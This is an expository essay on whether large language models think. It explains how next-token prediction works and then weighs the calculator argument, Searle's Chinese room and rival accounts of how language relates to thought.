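# Can Language Models Be Said to Think? The Calculator Argument and the View That Language Expresses Thought

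## What a language model computes and what the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a text and works out what is likely to come next. ChatGPT and similar chatbots, which run on language models, hold conversations, write software and solve competition mathematics problems. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to thinking.

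The dispute over whether machines can think predates language models. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing called the question too meaningless to discuss, but predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. That prediction has partly come true. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds that ordinary usage is shifting but educated opinion is still divided, and sides with those who doubt that current models think. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, argues that they do. How the models work is much less controversial than whether to call it thinking, so this section begins with how they work.

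### From a text to a list of probabilities

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that the phrase "language model" has two senses. People use it for the assistant they talk to, but in its narrower technical sense it means a system that gives each possible next word a probability, given the words so far.

Strictly, the unit is the token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and a piece need not mean anything on its own. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann (2026, in *Understanding Large Language Models*), a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291.

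The program then swaps each of those numbers for a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that gives an initial, rough representation of the token's meaning. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens, with more from the relevant ones. Attention compares vectors in pairs, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted sum, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues describe in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). For example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. After the last layer, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score.

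A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the text so far is "2 + 2 =" and, for simplicity, the only candidates are "4", "5" and "fish", with scores of 5, 2 and 0.

| Candidate | Score | *e* to that power | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
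|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 148.4 | 94.6% | 99.7% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 2 | 7.4 | 4.7% | 0.2% | 17.1% |
| fish | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6% | under 0.01% | 6.3% |

The next-token function is the whole computation that turns a text into a list of probabilities for the next token. It is fixed once training ends, so the same text gives the same list. Its size makes it hard to survey. Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Jurafsky and Martin mention, has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the function does.

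Sampling turns the list of probabilities into an answer by picking one token, usually with the help of a random number. The last two columns of the table show the effect of temperature, a setting that divides the scores before softmax is applied. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) explains that values below 1 shift probability towards the likely tokens and values above 1 towards the rare ones, with repetitive text at one extreme and incoherent text at the other. At temperature 1, the toy model above would print "5" about once in twenty-one tries, and the network's computation would be the same in those runs as in the correct ones. For this reason, *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes the distribution the model has learned from the text a user sees, which is one draw from that distribution under settings somebody chose.

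The program then adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the function again on the longer text, a process called the generation loop. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model may give "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" is added, "Darwin" becomes the likely continuation. The loop stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end of a response.

### Training, and the chatbot around the network

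Developers produce the next-token function by training a network, not by writing it by hand. In this process, called pretraining, they start with arbitrary parameters, have the network predict each token in an enormous amount of text from the tokens before it, and adjust the parameters after every miss so that the right token would have scored higher. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, played with people around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and is told the correct answer after each mistake. Guessing well requires a lot of knowledge. Knowing some arithmetic helps to complete "The square root of 4 is ...", and knowing about Virginia Woolf helps to complete "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is ..."

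A network that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a plausible continuation of the text, since lists of such requests exist. In post-training, developers fix this by training the network further on examples of instructions with good responses, then on pairs of responses of which people or another model preferred one, and then on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics. All of these stages change the parameters that pretraining set, and Lin stresses that they do not add a removable filter over a neutral core. The result is still a next-token function, but its probabilities now reflect which responses were preferred or correct, as well as how a text found on the web would continue.

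Training on checkable problems has also made models routinely write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the final answer. Users once had to prompt for it with worked examples. In one training problem, Herman feeds the birds half a cup of seed every morning and half a cup every afternoon through December, January and February. A model might first write that 31 + 31 + 28 makes 90 days, then that two halves make one cup a day, and finally that Herman needs 90 cups. The procedure is still the loop described above. The intermediate lines become part of the text, so "90 days" is already in the model's input when it reaches the answer.

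The field's vocabulary can mislead. Keller and Eisenmann put "reason" in quotation marks when they describe these extra tokens. Engineers also call running a trained model "inference". Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, remark that whether this is inference in the ordinary sense is part of the dispute.

A chatbot combines a network with ordinary computer code, which Van Duijn and colleagues call the "harness". This code assembles the model's input, runs outside tools and keeps track of the task. It usually puts instructions before the user's text. Chatting doesn't change the model's parameters, so if a chatbot seems to remember last week's conversation, the harness has copied notes from a separate store into the input. When given a sum, the network may write a request for a calculator program, and the harness then runs the calculator and adds the result to the text.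 Such tools can improve performance substantially. Lin cites a system that scored 0.83 on a genomics test by calling scientific databases, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

Someone who asks "does it think?" might mean the trained network, a single running conversation, or the entire product. Rapaport notes the difference between model and product and then mostly sets it aside. That is harmless for many purposes, but a premise such as "it only computes a fixed function" is true of the network, and applying it to a system that loops, stores notes and consults a database requires a further argument.

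### Four questions that tend to merge

People who doubt that a model thinks often also say that it doesn't understand what it is talking about, that its words have no meaning, and that it isn't conscious. These are different claims, and some can be true while others are false.

As Gottlieb and colleagues define it, thinking involves having thoughts and moving from one to another. They use "thoughts" broadly, to include momentary judgements as well as standing beliefs and desires. So asking whether language models think means asking whether anything in them counts as a thought, and whether the steps between such states are of the right sort.

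Understanding concerns how well a system grasps a subject. It comes in degrees and varies by topic, and a person can think hard about something without understanding it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts understanding into tiers. At the lowest tier, a model connects different forms of the same thing. At a higher tier, it learns facts about the world and tracks changes. At the top tier, it replaces many memorised facts with a compact procedure that produces them. Lin instead distinguishes using information appropriately across tasks, which current models do to a substantial extent, from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have and that Lin says models lack.

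Meaning is a matter of how words connect to the world. A railway timetable has meaning but doesn't think. The worry about language models is that a system trained only on text never connects its words to things in the world. Millière and Buckner (2026) survey replies to this worry in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Some hold that a name in a model's output refers to a person or place because the model picked it up from human writers who already used it that way, much as someone can refer to a historical figure they know almost nothing about. Koch, whom they discuss, holds that this can happen without the model having any mental states. If so, the output could have meaning even if the model doesn't think. To say that the model itself *means what it says* is a stronger claim, since that seems to require intentions.

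A system is conscious, in the sense at issue, if there is something it is like to be that system. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, treats this as a question in its own right. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models are unlikely to be conscious, although in one survey 67 per cent of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. They find no such agreement about reasoning, and they think whether models reason depends heavily on which account of reasoning one starts from.

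The dispute may be only about words. "Computer" was once the name of a human job, and people later applied it to machines without having discovered anything. Rapaport has some sympathy with this view, and thinks that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people take a system to be intelligent. Masley answers that people base predictions on the word. Those who decide that a model cannot "really think" conclude that it will never discover anything new, or that it cannot plan and so is not especially dangerous. These predictions can turn out false. Masley's point seems right, though it is a reason to check the predictions directly as well as to argue about the word.

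### Whether thinking has to be conscious

Many authors accept that thinking can be unconscious. Gottlieb and colleagues assume this without arguing for it. Millière and Buckner give the usual reason, which is that stricter accounts exclude too much. Much human reasoning may be unconscious, and animals seem to reason without the reflective self-awareness that some philosophers require. The idea will seem plausible to anyone who has given up on a crossword clue and had the answer come to them an hour later.

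Masley also uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is felt experience, and access consciousness, which is information being available to many parts of a mind at once. An outside observer could describe access consciousness completely as a flow of information. Masley claims that most human thinking needs neither kind, and that the rest needs access consciousness, which a machine could have without feeling anything.

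Others tie thought and consciousness more closely. Millière and Buckner mention Krakauer's view that genuine representation, the capacity to have something in mind, belongs to conscious and deliberate activities such as planning and imagining. Anyone who accepts this and also believes that thinking requires representations will find the idea of an unconscious thinker close to a contradiction. Rapaport takes an intermediate position, on which intelligence requires awareness of what one is saying, in the sense that a system's output feeds back into its own processing. This influence may be unconscious, but Rapaport also holds that making an experience conscious is what lets people talk and theorise about it, and that current models lack this. Masley traces resistance to unconscious thought to a picture of the mind as an inner theatre with a small spectator. Some people may hold that picture,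 but neither Krakauer's position nor Rapaport's obviously depends on it.

If thinking requires felt experience, and current models have none, then they do not think, whether or not they resemble calculators. Arguments from what a model computes matter only if unconscious thinking is possible.

According to one argument, a language model does not think because, like a calculator, it only maps inputs to outputs. Another view, which tends to support the opposite conclusion, is that at least some thinking takes place in language, and that language does not merely translate thoughts that were already complete.

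## The case that a language model is only a calculator

Few people believe that a pocket calculator thinks about a sum before displaying the answer. Critics of language models often hold that a model is the same sort of device with far more arithmetic in it. Put as strongly as possible, the calculator argument has four premises:

1. A function from texts to next-token probabilities is a complete description of what a language model does.
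2. A function from keystrokes to digits is, in the same way, a complete description of what a calculator does.
3. Calculators do not think.
4. A language model has nothing relevant to thinking that a calculator lacks.

Therefore, language models do not think.

The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. Premises 1 and 2 are meant to make premise 4 believable. A chatbot, unlike a calculator, can discuss a tenancy dispute, so anyone who claims there is no relevant difference between them needs to give a reason. The proposed reason is that each of them, fully described, is only a function.

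A critic can answer most of the obvious differences between a language model and a calculator. A model has hundreds of billions of parameters, but long division doesn't become thinking when the numbers get longer. The program around the model uses a random number to pick tokens, and an engineer could add the same feature to a calculator. The generation loop works much like the calculator key that carries the last answer into the next calculation. A chain of thought, on this view, is a set of intermediate results held in memory, and a researcher interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) adds that a lot of this text isn't useful. Training is harder to answer, since engineers design a calculator's circuits and nobody writes a model's parameters by hand. The critic has to hold that how a function came about makes no difference to what it is.

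Critics disagree, often without noticing, about what calculators and models both lack. There are at least three versions of the argument:

- **The mapping version:** a model only turns inputs into outputs, and nothing that only does this thinks.
- **The statistical version:** a model only continues text as its training data would, so any thinking on display is that of the people who wrote the data.
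- **The meaning version:** a model's symbols mean something only to the people who use it, so it has nothing to think about.

Someone can accept one of these versions and reject the others. John Searle, the best-known defender of the meaning version, thought that brains also carry out computations.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's answer

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. To guard against exaggerated hopes, she wrote that the Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. In the same note, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she added that the Engine could follow an analysis but not anticipate one.

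Although Lovelace anticipated the calculator argument, she did not regard the Engine as a calculator. Her notes, as quoted in *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes*, distinguish it from "mere 'calculating machines'" because it could combine general symbols in unlimited variety. Her objection was that the Engine could produce only what somebody had already worked out how to make it produce.

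Turing (1950) accepted that Lovelace had no evidence of a machine that could think for itself. But he argued that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, it could be programmed to mimic any digital machine that did think for itself. He thought this argument had probably not occurred to Lovelace, and that she had no obligation to make it.

Turing then took up two variants of Lovelace's remark. The first was that a machine never does anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow from a seed planted by teaching. The second was that a machine never surprises anyone. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had hurriedly calculated what they would do and got it wrong. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act of his own and was no credit to the machine.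 He answered that being surprised takes such an act whether the source is a person, a book or a machine.

Turing thought the complaint that machines cannot surprise us rested on a mistake that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to make. They assume that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once, so they see no merit in merely working the consequences out. Elsewhere in the paper he describes a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict its response to an untried number by studying its earlier replies. The program was a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, but people who saw only those could not tell how it worked.

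Turing's other response was to propose a machine that learns. He suggested programming something like a child's mind instead of an adult's, then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He had taught one such machine a few things, though by methods too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success. Lovelace's wording fits such a machine badly, and it fits a language model badly for the same reason. Developers know how to train a model, but not how to order it, step by step, to do what it ends up doing. A critic who wants to keep the spirit of her remark has to say instead that a model can do only what its training data have prepared it to do, which is the statistical version.

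Turing also noticed that people tend to be unimpressed when told how a machine could do something, because the method must be mechanical and they therefore find it "really rather base". He thought many objections of this kind were disguised forms of the argument that machines lack consciousness.

### The Chinese room

The most influential argument for the meaning version is in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one that is burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could give such answers because it stored general information about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" concluded that the program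 literally understood the story.

Searle tested this by imagining that he was carrying out the program himself. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside hand him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols with other symbols purely by shape. He follows the rules to work out which Chinese symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They also call the rules the program and the symbols he returns his "answers".

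Suppose he becomes so quick, and the rules are so good, that his answers match those of a native Chinese speaker. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and his answers in both languages look equally competent to them. Searle argues that he understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones, even though in the Chinese case he has everything that a computer running the program has. If following the program doesn't give him understanding, it doesn't give a computer understanding either. The argument doesn't depend on the details of Schank's program, so Searle applied the conclusion to every program.

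A person could in principle do the same with a language model. Running Llama 3.1 405B takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a clerk who did one operation a second would need about 25,000 years to produce one token. By Searle's reasoning, the clerk could complete a conversation in Chinese without learning what it was about.

Some researchers at Berkeley gave what is called the systems reply: the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered by having the man memorise everything and work outdoors, so that he contains the entire system and still doesn't understand Chinese. If someone insists that a Chinese-speaking subsystem inside him does, Searle replies that this subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle",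 while the English-speaking one knows that the stories are about hamburgers. Searle's answer assumes that nothing inside a person could understand what the person does not, and defenders of the systems reply reject that assumption.

Searle uses calculators as a clear case of machines that don't understand. His car and his adding machine understand nothing, he writes, because "they are not in that line of business". He treats the claim that an adding machine "knows how" to add as a metaphor, one that comes naturally because tools serve human purposes. He argues that a computer that prints "4" in response to "2 plus 2 equals?" does not know that "4" means four. It has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) but no semantics (what the symbols mean). Philosophers describe this as a difference between original and derived meaning. A person's belief that it is raining is about rain without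 anyone having to interpret it, while the digits on a display are about numbers only because people read them that way.

Searle later compressed the argument into a short proof, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls his "derivation from axioms". He argued that programs are purely formal, that minds have contents, and that form alone is not enough for content, so no program is enough by itself for a mind. Although the thought experiment concerns understanding, the conclusion also covers thinking, because a thought has to be about something, and a system whose symbols are about nothing has no thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Searle's aim as showing that digital computers can neither understand language nor think, now or in the future.

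None of this commits Searle to the mapping version. He held that the brain is a digital computer, in the weak sense in which everything is one, and that only a machine with causal powers equal to a brain's could think. He denied that running a program could supply those powers. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he saw no reason to think that a computer simulating understanding would actually understand anything.

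He also posed a dilemma for people who say that minds and computers both "process information". If the phrase implies that the information means something to whatever processes it, computers do not process information. If it implies only that something goes in and something else comes out, stomachs, thermostats and hurricanes process information too, and the similarity between computers and minds is trivial.

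The same program can also run on absurd materials. Searle borrows an example from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who showed how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. According to an abstract quoted in Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026), Adrian de Wynter recently built and trained a simple neural network inside the video game Age of Empires II, and points out that Lego bricks would in principle work too. De Wynter worries that people may interpret the same behaviour differently when it comes from a chatbot and when it comes from a game, unless they first agree on what they are measuring, but doesn't conclude that language models lack human-like attributes.

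### Dretske on signs and things

Searle assumed that an adding machine has "calculating capacities", though without meaning. In *Machines and the Mental* (1985), the philosopher Fred Dretske questioned whether machines really add at all. Adding is something one does with numbers, and a calculator handles only numerals, the marks that stand for numbers. If a manufacturer printed letters instead of digits on the keys and display, the circuits would work the same way, but nobody would say that the device was adding. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), Dretske argued more generally that symbols are not information in the true sense unless they have some relevance for whatever is manipulating them.

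Dretske saw that a lot would follow from admitting that calculators add, even if denying it may seem pedantic. Once a machine gets credit for even one mental ability, he says in a passage quoted in the philosopher Larry Hauser's *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, "the barriers between mind and machine have been breached", and there is no obvious reason to deny it the others.

Dretske and Searle disagreed about what a calculator would need in order to think. Searle looked to the biology of the brain, comparing thought to the production of milk, while Dretske looked to causal links between signs and the things they stand for. For example, when a dog hears a tin opener, the sound puts it into an internal state that is a reliable sign of food, and the dog has learned to run to the kitchen because the state is a sign of food. The sign therefore matters to the dog, regardless of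 how an observer interprets it. The digits in a calculator don't matter to the calculator in this way, but an engineer might build a machine whose internal signs did matter to it.

This makes Dretske's argument less final than Searle's. Applied to a language model, it raises a question about how a token such as "rain" is linked to actual rain. The link depends on millions of people who experienced rain and wrote about it. A critic will say that the connection belongs to them and not to the model, but requiring causal links doesn't by itself settle how direct they have to be.

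### Parrots, predictive text and words without a speaker

The best-known modern slogan for this view, "stochastic parrot", combines the statistical and meaning versions of the argument. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using probabilities about how they combine, without any reference to meaning. They objected in part that the text has no speaker trying to communicate something, a point Bender had already developed with Alexander Koller.

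Taken literally, the parrot comparison is too strong. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) gives the example of the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". A model answers 12 because it has picked up the pattern of adding the two numbers and then adding one. A parrot that had only heard ordinary sums would answer 11. The same paper keeps a more defensible version of the idea, that a model solves tasks by extrapolating from expectations it acquired in training. An article in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), also objects that the slogan dates from a time when models had mostly learned to predict text, whereas today's chatbots receive much more training after that. A critic can reply that this training changes which continuations are likely, but the model is still continuing text.

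Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, gives a more careful version of the statistical argument in *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024). In his view, someone who asks a model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words would most probably come next in the kind of text that people write. "Neil Armstrong" answers both questions correctly, but knowing which words are likely is different from knowing who walked on the Moon. Shanahan directs this argument at the bare network, and he considers the case more open for a larger system that could check its statements against the world and correct them.

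Technology writers have called language models "calculators for words" since at least 2023, and educators have compared the arrival of chatbots to that of calculators in classrooms. Both comparisons are mostly advice about how to use the tool, and someone can follow that advice without holding any view on whether the models think.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2026) makes a broader case in *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious*, which is mainly about consciousness but bears partly on thinking. Chiang observes that if a user asks for a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, a model will write a coherent one, and nobody will suppose that it has re-created either man. The model does the same kind of thing when asked for a conversation between a user and a helpful chatbot. Chiang argues that if a real person then types the user's lines, the chatbot is still as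 fictional as the Caesar in the first conversation. He compares the exchange to a game people used to play with their phones, in which they kept choosing the middle of three suggested words to see what sentence came out. The philosopher Henry Shevlin (2026), in *Contra Chiang on machine consciousness*, quotes him as calling conversations with models "cleverly disguised examples of sentence continuation".

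Chiang says that Claude, Anthropic's model, does not understand what it tells a person grieving for a dog. A search engine can find posts by people who have lost a dog, and nobody thinks the search engine understands them. He also denies that models can reason about morality. He treats this separately from the reasoning used to write code, because he thinks moral reasoning draws on emotion and on a history of making decisions and seeing how they affect others. Without that history, a model can only rephrase the moral reasoning in its training data.

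Chiang would seriously consider the possibility that engineers had built a conscious program, one that uses language intentionally, only after they had reached a long series of easier goals. They would first have to build an agent with a body that survives as well as a lizard, then one that copes with novelty like a mouse, then others that match the social life of wolves, the toolmaking of chimpanzees and, eventually, the ability of some animals to communicate by button board. By then the agents would have desires to communicate, but he writes that engineers would still be "light-years" from an agent that could learn to express its thoughts in grammatical sentences.

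Religious writers have reached similar conclusions. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) says that AI systems "do not understand what they produce" because they lack the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom. In *Dignity vs. consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Meghan Sullivan writes that human minds not only process information but also grasp truth, goodness and beauty. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel notes in *Don't dethrone consciousness!* (2026) that the Pope and Chiang both deny that models are intelligent or conscious. Hoel agrees with them about consciousness but thinks it is a mistake to insist that systems that can discuss most subjects at length understand nothing.

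### Which premise carries the weight

The mapping version depends mainly on the word "complete" in premise 1. It works only if the function from texts to probabilities leaves out nothing that matters to whether a system thinks. The same must hold for premise 2, or the comparison with a calculator doesn't support the argument. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a system lacks a capacity merely because its workings can be redescribed in low-level terms, such as multiplying matrices or predicting tokens.

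Premise 4 matters most to the statistical version of the argument, which succeeds only if learning to continue text leaves a model with nothing but patterns of wording. The comparison with a calculator matters little here, since a calculator has no training data and does not deal in likelihoods.

The meaning version supports premise 3 with the claim that calculators do not think because their digits mean nothing to them. It also requires premise 4 to hold for meaning in particular, so a model's tokens must be no better connected to the world than a calculator's digits are. Hauser would reject premise 3, because he thinks that a pocket calculator really does calculate and that calculating is a kind of thinking.

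## Two accounts of how language relates to thought

In *Of Words* (1690), the English philosopher John Locke argued that making articulate sounds isn't enough for language, since parrots can learn to do this and still don't have a language. Speakers must also use the sounds as signs of their "internal conceptions", so that listeners can find out what they have in mind.

Locke held that thoughts are complete before people put them into words, and that speech encodes them for others. This can be called the translation view. On the rival expression view, people form at least some of their thoughts while putting them into words. If the translation view is right, a system trained only on text has learned a code without having the thoughts that people use it to convey. If the expression view is right, the system works in a medium in which some thinking takes place.

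### Words as a code for thoughts

Locke reasoned that people need outward signs because their thoughts are invisible to one another, and they cannot enjoy the advantages of society without sharing them. For him, a word stands primarily for an idea in the mind of the person using it. He added that adults as well as children sometimes talk like parrots, because they have learned a word without the idea that goes with it. On this account, a fluent sentence is evidence of thought only if there is some reason to believe that an idea lies behind it.

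An obvious difficulty is that nobody can compare their own ideas with anyone else's. Schumann, in *Are there insurmountable limits to translation?*, objects that if words stood for private ideas, people could never be sure they were talking about the same thing, yet they usually understand each other without trouble. Locke noticed the problem and held that speakers also take their words to stand for other people's ideas and for real things. Schumann thinks Locke's theory did not justify this addition.

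The American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the translation view its modern form in *The Language of Thought* (1975). Fodor held that people think in an inner code, often called mentalese, which has something like words and grammar but is not English or any other public language. He argued, among other things, that a child learning the word "dog" has to guess what it applies to and test the guess. The child must be able to represent that guess before knowing the word, so the guess must be in some code other than English. If the child had to learn that code, the same problem would arise. So, Fodor concluded, the child must have an inner code that nobody has to learn.

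Fodor compared this code to the machine language of a computer. Programmers write in one language, and a compiler translates it into machine language, which the hardware runs directly. The hardware doesn't need to learn or interpret this language, because engineers built it to respond to those instructions. But the argument has a consequence that is hard to accept. If a child learns words by testing guesses, and can only make guesses that the inner code can represent, then the code must already be able to represent whatever those words will come to mean. Fodor largely accepted this, while others take it as a sign that children don't learn words by testing guesses.

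The psychologist Steven Pinker brought the idea of mentalese, an inner language of thought, to a wide readership in *The Language Instinct* (1994). He claims that to know a language is to know how to translate mentalese into strings of words and back. People without a language would still have mentalese, and babies and many animals presumably have simpler versions of it. Fraissler points out in *Thought, Language, and Reasoning* (2021) that it would then be trivially true that thought depends on language, since mentalese is itself a kind of language. The two views disagree about public languages, the ones people speak and write.

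Many people find the translation view obvious. The philosopher David Rosenthal defends it as common sense, holding that every act of speech expresses earlier thinking and that thinking often happens without speech. The view would also explain original and derived meaning, since sentences could get their meaning from the thoughts behind them. *Language and thought* (1999) calls it the standard picture among philosophers and linguists, but argues there are reasons to doubt it.

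### Three reasons to think that thoughts come first

Infants and animals seem to think. Pinker describes an experiment in which the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-old babies a doll, raised a screen in front of it, and let them see a hand put a second doll behind the screen. When the screen came down, the babies looked only briefly if there were two dolls, but stared if there was only one. They apparently expected two, though they had no words for numbers or anything else. In *Language Acquisition*, Pinker writes that virtually all modern cognitive scientists reject the idea that learning a language is learning to think.

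People search for the right word, and they sometimes reread a sentence they have written and realise it isn't what they meant. Pinker argues that there must then have been something they meant that was different from the sentence. He adds that people usually remember the gist of what they read but forget the wording, so the gist can't be the wording.

The third reason is that sentences leave out a lot of what people think. Someone who learns that Ralph is an elephant, that elephants live in Africa and that elephants have tusks will conclude that Ralph lives in Africa and has tusks. They will also know that Ralph shares Africa with the other elephants but has tusks of his own, although nothing in the wording marks the difference. Pinker concludes that people reason with something more explicit than English.

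*Thought, language, and the argument from explicitness* turns this into a general argument that natural languages don't carry thoughts, because whatever carries a thought has to be explicit and natural languages are not.

The second premise is hard to deny, since "It is raining" contains no word for a place but is normally about a particular one. The first premise is easier to question. A woman who steps outside and gets wet may think that it is raining without having any inner symbol for where she is. Her thought is about that place because she is standing there. If so, some thoughts may be no more explicit than the sentences people use for them. Even the article that sets out the argument gives language some function in thinking, though not that of carrying thoughts.

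### Thoughts that form in words

Wilhelm von Humboldt, an early nineteenth-century Prussian scholar, called language the formative organ of thought. Schumann quotes him as writing that thinking is "not merely dependent on language in general" but also, to some degree, determined by each particular language. Humboldt thought that words help give concepts their unity rather than only label concepts people already have. He made an exception for concepts that mathematicians and scientists construct, which he thought people could translate without loss.

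Humboldt claimed both that thinking depends on having a language and that speakers of different languages think differently. Fraissler accepts a version of the first claim but argues that it implies nothing about differences between languages. The expression view doesn't need the second claim. Humboldt also kept part of Locke's account. He wrote that people in conversation strike the same key on each other's mental instruments, and that each then forms a corresponding concept, but never quite the same one.

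The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave a more detailed account in *Thinking and Speech* (1934). He rejected two theories common in his day. Behaviourists held that thought was speech without the sound, which left no relationship between the two to study. Psychologists of the Würzburg school in Germany treated words as clothing for thoughts that had formed without them. In Vygotsky's view, thought is "not expressed but completed in the word". In another English translation, excerpted in New Learning Online's *Vygotsky on Thought and Language*, thought comes into existence through words.

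Vygotsky drew some of his evidence from child development. Children begin with single words and later build sentences, so their outward speech grows from parts to wholes. Meaning develops in the opposite direction. A child's first word expresses what a whole sentence would, and only later does the child divide that meaning into parts. Vygotsky held that learning to assemble sentences helps children break up their thoughts. He also cited the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's finding that children use words like "because" and "although" correctly well before they consciously grasp the logical relations involved.

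This is suggestive but doesn't refute the translation view. Fodor could say that the child's thoughts had parts all along, and that the child was slowly learning to encode them.

Vygotsky agreed that something comes before the words. A man who sees a barefoot boy in a blue shirt running down the street thinks of the boy, the shirt, its colour and the running all at once, but has to mention them one after another. Vygotsky compared thought to a cloud that releases a shower of words. He added that the same words can express different thoughts. "The clock fell" may explain why a clock has stopped, or it may tell someone in the next room what made a noise. The new information is the fall in the first case and the clock in the second.

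Vygotsky disagrees with the translation view about whether what comes before the words is already a complete thought. He discusses a character in a story by the Russian writer Gleb Uspensky who wanders about in misery because he can't find words for something on his mind. According to Vygotsky, the man has begun to think, just as someone trying to recall something has begun to remember it, but his thought has not succeeded. So searching for the right word doesn't show that the thought was complete. It may show only that the person had thought far enough to notice that a word was wrong.

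Ludwig Wittgenstein made a different objection to the translation view in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In section 329 he wrote that when he thinks in language, no meanings pass through his mind alongside the words, and that "the language is itself the vehicle of thought". A few sections later he asked readers to say a sentence with understanding, then to do only what accompanied the words, without saying them. Most people will have trouble finding anything to do. Wittgenstein also denied that looking for the right expression is always like translating. Sometimes a person describes a picture that comes to mind, and sometimes they give in to a mood and the words come.

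Brandt, in *Wittgenstein and Sellars on Thinking*, explains why the idea of an accompanying process is tempting. Sounds and ink marks seem to have no meaning of their own, so it looks as if something in the mind has to give them meaning. If that something is another set of symbols, as it is for Fodor, it should behave like symbols, but Brandt argues that thoughts don't. People can identify a sentence before settling what it means, which is why it makes sense to ask what someone meant by it, but they cannot identify a thought without already knowing what it is about. Fodor's comparison with machine language explains how a system could use inner symbols without interpreting them, but not how those symbols come to be about anything.

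Section 329 begins with the case of thinking in language, and it leaves open whether people also think in other ways. Schumann, following the Wittgenstein scholar Peter Hacker, holds that thinking has no medium, whether English or mentalese. Talking silently to oneself is neither necessary nor sufficient for thinking. An advertising jingle, for example, can run through someone's head without their thinking about the product.

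The philosopher Charles Taylor divides theories of language into designative and constitutive ones, most fully in *The Language Animal* (2016). On a designative theory, such as Locke's, words stand for things that people could have in mind without them. On a constitutive theory, which Taylor prefers and traces to Humboldt and others, language makes new kinds of thought, feeling and relationship possible. For example, an animal can be angry, but indignation also involves judging that somebody has done wrong, which Taylor thinks requires language.

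In another of his examples, two strangers are travelling together through stifling heat, and one says to the other, "Whew, it's hot." Both already knew this, but the remark turns the heat from something each had noticed separately into something they are attending to together. It is hard to explain why anyone would bother to make the remark if speech only delivers information.

### Merleau-Ponty on the silence before speech

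The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty wrote in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) that "speech does not translate a ready-made thought; rather, speech accomplishes thought." He added that an orator doesn't think before speaking, or even while speaking, because the speech is the thought. Yet people often think in silence, and calling speech an expression of thought suggests that the thought existed before the speech. Merleau-Ponty appears to accept both points, and his readers disagree about how he could reconcile them with his account.

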